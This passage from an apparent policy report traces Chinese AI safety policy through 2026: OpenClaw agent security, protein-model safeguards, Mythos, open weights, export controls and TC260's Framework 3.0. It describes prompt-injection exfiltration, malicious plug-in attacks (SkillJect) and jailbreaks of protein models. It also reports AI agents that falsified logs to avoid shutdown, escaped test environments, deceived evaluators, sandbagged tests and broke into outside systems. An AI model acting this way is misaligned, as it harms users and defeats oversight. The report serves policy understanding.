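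The difference affects what officials are likely to do. An ethics committee is the natural response to a scientist who crosses an ethical line, but the risk of a terrorist using a chatbot requires testing what the chatbot will reveal. Chinese officials have a particular reason to think about ethics in this field because the scientist He Jiankui caused a scandal in 2018 by announcing the birth of gene-edited babies.

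The central government's arms-control white paper of November 27, 2025 describes the risks from combining AI and dual-use chemicals (those with both peaceful and military uses) as "increasingly prominent." According to AI Safety in China, it appears to be the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight this combination. The white paper's sections on biological, nuclear and cyber issues do not mention risks from AI.

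The white paper's omission could reflect a low priority for biology, but it is fairly weak evidence that Beijing had considered biological misuse and dismissed it. A more ordinary explanation is that Beijing wanted to advertise a recent workshop on chemical safety and AI that China held jointly with the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The biological weapons treaty has no comparable inspection body. AI Safety in China gives the same explanation and notes that other Chinese government bodies have discussed AI and biology elsewhere.

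On September 1, 2026, Wang Lihong, deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk at a press conference for the national cybersecurity week. Wang said that AI has lowered the barrier to entry in biology, genetics and other fields with high ethical risks, and warned that this could lead to breaches of research ethics (孙 2026, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*).

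A few days later, AI Safety in China ran a headline saying that the regulator had flagged "AIxBio risks." The headline was accurate, but a Western reader would probably take it to mean biological weapons, which Wang didn't mention in the reported remarks. Wang placed biology between illegal online content and job losses, but put loss of control and the spread of hacking skills in a category of their own. There, Wang said that extreme loss of control needed a high degree of vigilance.

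Two weeks later a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry how China assessed the risk that people could use AI to make biological weapons. According to 第一财经's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China took all kinds of AI risk seriously and pointed to Framework 3.0, which had come out the day before. Guo's answer didn't mention biology, though the question gave him an easy opportunity to name the risk. Foreign ministries often avoid specifics, so the omission is weak evidence of what officials believe.

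The preface to Framework 3.0 is a better guide to TC260's priorities. It highlights automated cyberattacks, digital risks that spread into the physical world, and AI that improves itself faster than people can predict or control, but it doesn't mention biological weapons.

### Can researchers make biological models safer?

Chinese researchers have worked more directly on the problem. Some are trying to make protein language models less likely to produce harmful sequences. These models generate protein sequences much as a chatbot generates sentences.

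According to a summary in AI Safety in China, a team at Zhejiang University developed a method called knowledge-guided preference optimization. The team built a "protein safety knowledge graph," a large database that links harmful and harmless proteins through their known biological properties, and used these links to train models to favor the harmless ones. The team tested the method on three models, ProtGPT2, Progen2 and InstructProtein, and found that they became safer while keeping their useful abilities.

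This approach is attractive because a cruder filter might remove a lot of legitimate biology along with the dangerous parts. But the database can only steer a model away from harms that biologists have already recognized, and someone who downloads the model may be able to train the preference away.

SafeProtein is a test for such weaknesses. Researchers from Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Zhejiang University, Stanford and Princeton collected 429 toxins and viral proteins that experiments had shown to be harmful, then tried to get protein models to reproduce them despite the models' safeguards. The attacks succeeded up to 70 percent of the time. The models tested included ESM3, from an American start-up, and ByteDance's DPLM2.

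The 70 percent figure is the highest rate the researchers found, not an average. The test used known proteins, so a successful attack mostly reproduced information that scientists already had, and a sequence alone is far from a weapon. But the test shows that these safeguards were unreliable. A developer that relies on removing dangerous examples from the training data should check whether the model can still reconstruct them.

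Other Chinese work deals with language models whose weights are public. Researchers at Peking University and Tsinghua tried to erase hazardous knowledge from models so that no one could recover it by retraining them. Their method is meant to permanently change how a model represents the knowledge internally, instead of just training the model not to express it. They tested it partly on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and reported better results than with other methods.

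Researchers at South China University of Technology instead trained a model to respond to dangerous questions with harmless but irrelevant answers, such as instructions for making coffee. If an attacker then retrains the model to be harmful, it loses much of its general ability to follow instructions. The method beat alternatives on several benchmarks.

These methods are well suited to China, where many developers publish their models' weights. But a user can still give the model outside documents, as with a model trained on filtered data. Neither paper shows that a major Chinese developer has used its method in a released model.

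### Safeguards at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

In 2025, Western developers began to let biological risk affect how they released models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it activated stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training acquire a biological weapon. One reason was a trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring such a weapon. Participants who used a version of the model without safeguards wrote plans that scored about two and a half times as high as those of participants with only ordinary internet access.

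The trial was small, and a better plan on paper doesn't mean that someone could carry it out. As a precaution, Anthropic added classifiers that check conversations for dangerous biological content and can block an answer, and it strengthened protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the problem as dual use, since the abilities that help scientists can also help people who want to cause harm.

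OpenAI made a similar decision that July, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "high" biological capability, again as a precaution, and applied refusals, monitoring and account enforcement. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes layered safeguards and work with outside experts, including plans for a biodefense summit.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has two capability levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Its planned responses include securing the model's weights and limiting misuse after deployment. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, points out that one level applies to "significant" harm and the other to "severe" harm, but that the framework does not explain how to tell the two apart in practice.

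Developers other than the three companies also have such policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the American evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers that had published frontier safety policies as of December 2025, none of them Chinese. These policies typically set thresholds for capabilities such as helping to develop biological weapons.

Western safeguards mostly depend on the developer continuing to serve the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, accordingly focuses its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) on malicious people with legitimate access to a system. Classifiers and account bans can work well against such people, but a Chinese developer couldn't protect an open-weight model by copying Anthropic's system.

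That makes TC260's advice to leave weapons data out of training more valuable, because leaving it out is one of the few safeguards that remain after someone downloads a model's weights. But the advice is not binding, and a developer that follows it still needs to test the model's biological capabilities to find out whether it worked.

### Is biology the risk China neglects most?

Commentators often say that China pays less attention to biological misuse than to cyberattacks or loss of control. The AI authorities and the bodies that test models do seem to pay less attention to it than to cyberattacks. The latest reports from CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory each presented new cyber tests but no new biological ones.

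Chinese experts have been considerably more active than this suggests. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, wrote in 2025 that AI models with their safeguards removed could lower the technical barriers to bioterrorism. Xiao also complained that the Biological Weapons Convention has no binding verification system. *人工智能时代的生物安全治理* (高, 2026) calls for a combination of "soft" and "hard" law on AI and biosecurity. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026) examines AI misuse by terrorists and criminal groups, and whether China and the United States can contain it together.

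Some of this work has produced joint positions with foreign organizations. Four organizations with Chinese links, including Tianjin University's biosecurity center and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, endorsed INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). Two months later, after unofficial US-China talks, China's main arms-control association (CACDA) and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, issued the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026). It calls for cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing modern biology.

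In April 2026 Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang joined Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in London for the fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety. According to 清华大学智能产业研究院(AIR)'s *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the participants asked countries to work together against the spread of AI tools for cyberattacks and biological misuse. The most specific forecast in that account, however, was about hacking. The participants warned that groups with limited technical ability could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

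None of these statements binds a developer. The Biosecurity Law is still the best evidence against the claim of neglect, because it can stop an attacker at the laboratory. The claim is therefore much stronger for the testing of AI models than for biosecurity as a whole. China has no comparably strong law to serve as a second line of defense against an AI that escapes its operators' control.

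## January to June 2026: AI agents and the turn to cyber risk

In early 2026, cyber risk got much more practical attention in China than biological weapons or loss of control. China already had strong institutions for handling cyber risk. The emergency center CNCERT responds to incidents, the industry ministry runs a database of software flaws, the police and the Ministry of State Security issue their own warnings, and the Cybersecurity Law was already in force. Cyber failures also leave evidence that officials can count, such as exposed computers and malicious plug-ins, while AI-assisted pathogens and agents that escape their operators were still mostly hypothetical.

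### OpenClaw and the "lobster" craze

Chinese researchers were soon trying to secure OpenClaw, an open-source agent that an Austrian programmer created to connect a language model to a user's own computer. Given a request in plain language, OpenClaw can open files, run commands, control a browser or call outside services, so it needs much wider permissions than a chatbot does.

The program's logo is a red lobster, so Chinese users called running it "raising a lobster." *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) describes it as the latest craze in China's AI sector, with people queuing to get it on their laptops. The cities of Hefei and Shenzhen adopted policies to support its use, according to *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (Qi, 2026). Cloud companies offered one-click installation, and Tencent launched a version for its messaging app WeChat in March. *China catches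 'lobster fever' as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (Global Voices, 2026) reports that many people lost interest within a month because running an agent at home took too much time, skill and money.

The first official warning came on February 5, when the industry ministry's database flagged security risks in some versions. CNCERT followed on March 10. It called the default settings "extremely fragile," China Daily (2026) reported, and said that an attacker who found one way in could easily take full control. The Hacker News (2026) lists CNCERT's four specific concerns:

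- hidden instructions on a web page could trick the agent into leaking data
- the agent could misunderstand its user and permanently delete important information
- attackers could publish malicious "skills," the plug-ins that give the agent new abilities
- attackers could exploit flaws in OpenClaw that researchers had already disclosed

Three days later, a center under the Ministry of Public Security reported that it had found more than 200,000 active OpenClaw systems reachable over the internet, about 23,000 of them in China, according to Zhao (2026), in *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*. By default, the program accepted connections from any outside address without requiring a login. 第一财经 reported that 336 of the 3,016 plug-ins in OpenClaw's main marketplace, about one in nine, contained malicious code. The center also warned that agents could ignore instructions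 or act without permission. This was the closest these early warnings came to discussing loss of control, though the center treated it as a problem with permissions.

The Ministry of State Security published its own manual on March 17. In it, the ministry warned of hijacked devices, stolen data, misinformation and fraud, according to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026). The ministry told users to give the agent as few permissions as possible, check its activity logs and run it in an isolated environment.

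The ministry called this the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual," and the humorous name probably helped it spread. The phrase passed 1 million views on the social network RedNote, according to AI Safety in China, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. These numbers are remarkably high for advice about software permissions, but they don't show how many people changed their settings.

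Authorities went beyond advice and restricted OpenClaw on office computers in government agencies and state companies, according to Bloomberg, which reported that the ban also covered the families of military personnel. The restrictions seem to have varied. One employee told Reuters that their agency had discouraged staff from installing OpenClaw but had not banned it, according to Futurism.

Qihoo 360, one of China's largest security companies, also made a basic mistake when it released an assistant based on OpenClaw. It accidentally included a private encryption key in the installation package that attackers could have used to intercept users' communications (OECD, *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product*, 2026).

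Most of the early advice relied on users to protect themselves, although some had queued for help with installation. Later guidance divided the work among individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers, with separate recommendations published by CNCERT and an industry association on March 22 (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, in which CAICT plays a leading part, tested cloud providers' versions of OpenClaw. Focusing on cloud providers is sensible because one provider can fix the default settings for all its customers.

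### TC260's working group

On March 20, during the craze, TC260 announced its AI safety working group, WG9. Until then, a special group for emerging technologies had handled most of the committee's AI safety work, alongside subjects such as quantum computing.

WG9 first met on March 31 in Zhuhai. Its 89 member organizations included the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). Concordia AI joined later. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, who chairs the group, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognize each other's test results.

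The six priorities that TC260 published on April 4 were more ordinary:

- grading AI applications by risk
- assessing how mature an organization's AI security is
- AI companions
- agent safety
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

None of them mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Work on agents and guardrails could help with all three, depending on what the drafters put into the standards.

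The CAC made the most consequential proposal at the Zhuhai meeting, a mandatory national standard for agent applications. China Mobile, a state telecommunications company, is leading the drafting. The proposal covers agents on phones, on computers and in the cloud, and includes limits on permissions and tools, human intervention in high-risk operations, activity logs and an emergency shutdown. TC260 had already recommended shutdown mechanisms in Framework 2.0, but this standard would require them.

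Some participants objected that nobody had clearly defined an "intelligent agent," that the technology was immature and that early binding rules could hinder innovation. The definition is a real problem, since a loose one could cover almost any app with a chatbot. Immaturity is a weaker objection to a shutdown button, which is most useful while the technology is unreliable. WG9's leaders expected to publish the mandatory standard on AI companions in April 2027, and the agent standard seems unlikely to come much sooner.

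### Eleven threats to agents

Soon afterwards TC260 published a 90-page report on agent security. It identifies 11 threats in how agents perceive, plan, remember and act, and gives countermeasures. According to AI Safety in China, the report concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorized use of tools and cascading failures.

A data leak often begins when an agent reads outside content. Ordinary software usually keeps commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as text, so a sentence hidden on a web page can act as a command. *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (2026) lists this lack of separation among the main structural weaknesses of agents. The security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on OpenClaw in which hidden text makes the agent write a link to the attacker's website with confidential data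 in the address. A messaging app such as Telegram then opens the link automatically to create a preview, which sends the attacker the data before anyone clicks.

A malicious plug-in can lead an AI agent to use tools without authorization. SkillJect, an automated attack built by researchers, hides malicious code in a plug-in's helper script and adds a harmless-looking instruction to the documentation that leads the agent to run the script. The attack succeeded 95 percent of the time across four models, compared with 11 percent for cruder attempts. Filters that look for suspicious instructions miss the attack because the instruction looks like a normal step in the work. A better defense would compare what the documentation describes with what the code does.

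An agent's memory can make an attack last. If an attacker gets an agent to store a false record that a bank account belongs to a supplier, the agent may use that account weeks later. Deleting the attacker's original message doesn't help unless someone also removes the record from the agent's memory.

Cascading failures happen when agents rely on each other's work. For example, a purchasing agent might accept a forged invoice and pass it to a payment agent, which treats it as already checked. Each agent does its own job correctly, so monitoring them one at a time may not reveal the problem.

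These examples all begin with an error or an attacker, but an agent can also cause harm by pursuing its task too aggressively. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten models tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the models misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Some agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. The researchers designed the dilemmas to provoke this behavior, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. TC260's countermeasures include limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests its drafters had such cases in mind.

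The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The first of these six is a basic security framework, and others cover testing, grading, connections between agents, and groups of agents that work together. TC260 then released a practice guideline on deploying and using agents on July 1, as USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* notes. Comments on a draft about interactions between agents closed on August 12, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026).

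The government still wanted people to use agents. On May 8 the CAC and two other ministry-level bodies issued guidelines to standardize and promote them, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines support a target of more than 70 percent adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027. They also sort decisions into those only the user can make, those the agent can make with the user's permission, and those the agent can make alone. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* adds that users keep the final say. This control may be hard to preserve at 70 percent adoption, because people who approve dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them.

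### Mythos: a shared danger or an American advantage?

Mythos raised a different cyber problem. OpenClaw exposed its own users to attack, whereas Mythos could find ways into other people's systems.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. According to CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Anthropic engineers, some "with no formal security training," could ask the model to find a serious flaw overnight and have a working exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in) the next morning. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the widely used video software FFmpeg and escaped from a restricted test environment. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen.

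Anthropic did not release the model to the public but set up Project Glasswing, which gave a limited version to organizations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation so that they could find and fix software flaws. No Chinese company took part.

Some Chinese commentators saw Mythos as a danger to everyone. A security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an told a technology outlet that the model mattered mainly because it lowered the barrier to attacks. Wen'an also thought it sensible to give large companies a head start on defense, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. GeekPark, another technology outlet, published a defense of Anthropic's decision to withhold the model, but a sister publication compared the arrangement to collecting protection money.

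Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC stressed the American advantage. Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the same open-source software as American ones, but Glasswing members would learn about its flaws first. IDC expected that Chinese defenders would have to find and fix those flaws alone.

IDC's argument is partly right. Once the maintainers of an open-source program publish a fix, Chinese users can install it too. But attackers can study the same fix to learn where the flaw was, so anyone who updates slowly is in more danger than before. Glasswing would not help software used only in China.

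Li Yan (2026), a senior figure at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, took the American-advantage view much further in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*. Li described Glasswing as an "exclusive AI club" and an attempt to preserve technological leadership. Li wanted China to develop "independent and controllable" technology, which recalls the older meaning of "controllable" in Chinese policy. The essay gives more space to American dominance than to what criminals could do with such a model, and it mentions concern about misuse only as Anthropic's reason for withholding the model.

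The government said little in public. In May, Sheehan told ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that people who deal with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy had given him conflicting accounts. In some accounts, officials considered Mythos another cyber problem of a kind they had long handled, while in others they seemed shaken. According to a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, Chinese officials had asked for access to the model without success.

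By August, the officials' concerns were more visible. Bloomberg's sources, as summarized in OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, said Beijing feared that such models would be used against China. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* adds that officials questioned why Anthropic had denied China access for normal purposes. The sources were anonymous and spoke shortly before a planned summit, when both governments had reasons to shape the story, but their account fits the earlier request for access.

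Chinese security contractors admitted that they had no tools comparable to Mythos, and some wanted to build them. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of Qihoo 360, said that the winners would be those who led in building "a new generation of offensive and defensive systems." Chinese readers could therefore agree that Mythos was dangerous and still try to build a similar system.

### GLM-5.2 and the length of the lead

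In mid-June Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, under a license that allows almost any use. CAISI, the US government's testing center, found its cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). AISI's tests placed it level with closed models released from November to February. The best Chinese open-weight model therefore came out about four to seven months after the closed models it matched.

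Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2 and Mythos performed in roughly the same range on targeted tests of finding flaws. Some commentators concluded that GLM-5.2 had already caught up with Mythos. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) interpreted the evidence more narrowly, which seems right. Finding a flaw in code is only part of an attack. Mythos stood out because it could also turn previously unknown flaws into working exploits with little help, and the tests didn't show that GLM-5.2 could do this.

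But the difference was only months. If the same lag applied to Mythos, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which beat two newer American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this time the company gave access only to selected security partners.

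GLM-5.2 had no such restriction. Within two weeks of its release, people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easy it was to get around its safeguards, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). But defenders could download it too, and for Chinese hospitals and banks outside Glasswing, it was probably one of the best tools available for checking their own software.

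### New priorities or faster work?

The dates suggest that events in the first half of 2026 mostly sped up existing plans. Before the OpenClaw warnings of March, Chinese drafters were already working on a national framework for agent security and a standard for the protocol that connects models to tools. Thirteen Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety in early February. On February 10 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, though it did not say when it would test for all of them. Mythos could not have prompted the creation of WG9 or its priorities, because TC260 published both before Anthropic's announcement.

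OpenClaw raised the political importance of agent safety, and it may have helped the CAC argue for a mandatory standard. Mythos had less visible effect on the rules. The agent standards are meant to protect users and keep agents within their permissions. They would do little to stop someone from downloading a capable Chinese model and using it to attack a water company in China or abroad.

Chinese developers were also poorly prepared to judge that risk before a release. Sheehan said in May that their testing for frontier risks was nowhere near the level of American laboratories, partly because they already put so much effort into complying with government rules. Two months after Mythos, Z.ai was still able to publish the weights of the most cyber-capable open model AISI had tested. The clearest sign of a change in priorities came only after that release, when officials met AI companies to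 discuss limits on exporting advanced models. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, dates the meeting to early July at the latest.

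## July to December 2026: open weights, Framework 3.0 and plans for an AI law

### Xi supports both open source and human control

On July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. Officials were considering limits on exporting advanced models at the time, but Xi told the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source," according to The Wire China. He also said that AI should "always remain under human control," according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The day before Xi spoke, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding.

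Chinese leaders had called for human control before, but Xi's wording was partly new. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in a DigiChina forum that this was Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" (*shikong*) as a risk specific to AI. In January he had warned about future technologies in general. Chinese officials use the word so broadly that this is only modest evidence of concern about AI resisting its operators, and Arcesati is also cautious about it.

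Arcesati finds another clue in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "derivative" risks, because inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design. But the 2025 edition of the national framework had already used both terms, and its inherent risks covered much more than models that misbehave. Xi's use of the terms is better evidence that the standards committee's vocabulary was now in use at the top of the Party.

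Xi also called for new laws, risk monitoring and emergency response. He had already mentioned the last two in remarks to the Politburo in April 2025. Kendra Schaefer of the consulting firm Trivium China expected the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what developers can publish.

### An organization built around access to models

At the same conference, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. It is based in Shanghai and aims to close the "intelligence gap" between rich and developing countries.

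*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) compares WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created in the 2010s to finance projects in developing countries. WAICO mainly offers access to AI models instead of loans, and anyone can already download those models. Schaefer notes that few of China's earlier efforts to found technology-governance bodies have succeeded. She finds this offer more attractive than most but wants to see a broader range of countries join.

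So far WAICO has mattered more for development than for frontier risk. But it could affect safety policy indirectly, because a government that has promised other countries access to its models will find it harder to stop releasing them.

### Why Beijing likes open weights

Cheung and Wang trace the policy mainly to a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent as much computing power as the United States and that this put it two years behind. Publishing a model's weights lets developers around the world improve it and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to it directly, which helps them compete with Nvidia.

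Open models also bring China influence. Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads in 2025, and developers have posted more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face. Zhang Huibin, a law professor, expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

Companies have their own reasons for releasing open weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said American customers won't accept a Chinese company's API (access to a model running on the developer's own servers), so the company has to release its models openly to enter that market. Tech Policy Press adds that Chinese start-ups have too few chips to serve many users while also training their next models. If other people run the model, the start-up needs fewer chips.

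Some Chinese scholars also treat open weights as a form of security (*anquan*) in the sense of national independence, which has little to do with preventing misuse. A bank or ministry that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad and can lose access at any time. A Chinese closed model keeps the data in the country, but its owner could still cut off service. Only an organization that holds the weights can run the model offline and train it further on classified data.

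A better safety argument is that defenders need capable models too. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. A closed model that refuses to discuss malicious code can hinder people responding to an attack.

### The case for holding some models back

The main argument against open weights is that a release can't be undone. At a round table that the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court held in May, Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised the worry that neither the developer nor the regulator can see where the weights go after people modify them and pass them on.

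Huang Li, a legal scholar, wants the government to keep a "negative list" of models that developers may not publish. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone synthesize components of biological or chemical weapons or find system vulnerabilities. This is the most direct Chinese proposal for dealing with misuse of open models. But almost any strong coding model can find some vulnerabilities, so regulators would need to set a threshold, which requires capability tests that China's filing system lacks.

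A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of today's largest models changes little. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the one country that has it, the United States, already has better models. The point about computing power is fair for a lone amateur, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and won't run on a home computer. But a criminal group can rent servers, and breaking into one hospital's systems doesn't require running the model at large scale. The engineer also considered only threats to China, and not attacks on victims in other countries.

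A Chinese company that stops publishing its best model may have financial reasons and is not necessarily responding to risk. Schaefer points out that frontier models are becoming more expensive to train, which makes closed, paid models more tempting.

### Three tiers

Several prominent legal scholars favor treating models differently according to how sensitive they are, an approach known in Chinese policy as tiered management. Chen Bing of Nankai University set out a version at the May round table:

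- Basic and general-purpose technology: developers file with the regulator and can then release it.
- Strategic and frontier technology: developers need a security assessment and face substantive export controls.
- Core technology that bears on national security: developers in principle don't open-source it, or do so only within a strictly controlled scope.

By late July, a commentary account run by state television was explaining the idea to a general audience. Cheung and Wang conclude that Beijing is "converging" on tiered management. This seems a little strong, because they also acknowledge that scholars and official media were still only discussing the system. Their better evidence is that the commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on the most advanced models. According to Trivium China, the talks covered possible limits on transferring training data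 and model weights abroad. Officials also suggested treating the leakage or theft of AI technology as an offense under the National Security Law, so they seem to have been worried about losing secrets as well as about misuse.

### What the October export controls cover

On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalog of export bans and restrictions. Companies may not export a prohibited technology and need a license to export a restricted one. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 14 prohibited and 26 restricted items, of which 23 concern AI. The prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defense or core government functions.

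| Case | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| A company installs a model containing restricted technology on servers abroad | Covered |
| Foreign customers use a model through an API, a website or an app | Not covered |
| Technology is already public through open-source release or academic papers | Not covered |
| A company exports open-source technology | Simplified licensing |
| A Chinese company runs its own computing center abroad | Simplified licensing |

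Some of the ministry's reasons overlap with concerns about frontier AI risk. It wants to prevent the misuse of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Another aim, quoted in Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), is to prevent "the risk of losing control over technologies and their improper proliferation." This refers to a government losing control over who gets a technology, not to an AI escaping its operators.

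Leaving API access out of the draft is sensible for both business and safety, because Chinese companies can keep selling to foreign customers, and a developer that runs the model itself can monitor users and block dangerous requests. The exemption for public technology is harder to assess. Controls on weights that anyone can already download would be pointless, but the important decision comes before a developer uploads them. The draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports instead of a complete exemption, which seems to leave room for officials to review some releases before upload, and how strictly they use that power will matter more than the exemption for public technology.

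Concordia AI headlined its analysis of the draft controls in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, "not the end of open weight," and that seems right. The draft is milder than what officials discussed in July, which was restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

The bans also use a different test from the one Huang proposed, because they depend on what data a model was trained on and whom it serves. A model trained on public data could therefore be excellent at hacking and still fall outside the banned categories described in Global Times, though it might need a license as a restricted technology. The draft also includes a few biomedical technologies involving pathogenic microorganisms, so it touches on biological risk separately from its treatment of AI models.

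### Framework 3.0: from hypothetical AI to reported behavior

TC260 released the third edition of its framework on September 14, while the export controls were still under discussion. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models improve their own algorithms and each improvement helps with the next. It says people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this progress will go beyond what they can foresee and control.

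This is a more specific worry than the sudden "leap" in intelligence that TC260 had described in 2025. It includes a mechanism that developers can observe, for example by measuring how much of their research AI does. But the preface calls only for attention and vigilance. A speaker at a national computing conference in October proposed four more practical rules, according to 李 (2026), in *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*. AI may improve itself, but it may not approve its own upgrades, rewrite its ultimate goals, acquire more resources or expand its own permissions. A company could follow the first rule by requiring a person to sign off on each new model that AI helped to build.

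In its principles, TC260 balances these worries against growth. It calls innovation the "first priority" and wants regulators to tolerate mistakes when new products are tested in regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials). It also wants prompt action against risks to human survival, and research on shared international norms for catastrophic AI risks.

The fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, has the same title as in the 2025 edition, but TC260 now singles out out-of-control behavior by agents as a prominent risk to prevent. It asks for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, and for AI to remain under human control at all times.

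#### Models that hide what they can do

The biggest change is in the list of risks. The first edition mentioned loss of control only at the end, as something future AI might cause. The third edition puts "behavior that deviates from expectations" in the first group, with basic safety problems of models such as hallucination and weak safeguards. TC260 writes that a model trying to complete a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorization. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

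In one of the reported cases, some models recognized that they were being tested and, to get a better result, deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. TC260 concludes that such behavior challenges the validity of safety evaluations. This is especially relevant to Chinese regulation because the CAC's filing process relies heavily on question banks, and a pass means less if a model can tell when it is being tested. The filing rules do not yet address this problem.

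TC260 doesn't name the models in its examples, but its description of a model that broke into outside systems to raise its test scores closely matches the July incident at OpenAI. State television covered that incident extensively. 央视新闻's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) recounts a briefing by a United Nations scientific panel, which found that the agents had set up communication across isolated environments, deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating, all without human instruction.

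In the same report, Zeng Yi explained that AI learns unscrupulous methods from internet data and may use them to solve a problem without meaning to hurt anyone. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua said discussions of human control had become more concrete because there were now real cases to investigate. But American failures are easy for Chinese state media to cover, so this coverage is weaker evidence of concern about Chinese models. One Chinese model, Kimi K3, got around a British test environment in August.

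#### Three kinds of cyber risk

TC260 divides cyber risk into three problems, which need different responses:

- Attack skills spread. People can launch complex attacks with instructions in ordinary language, and can even build and distribute autonomous cyber weapons.
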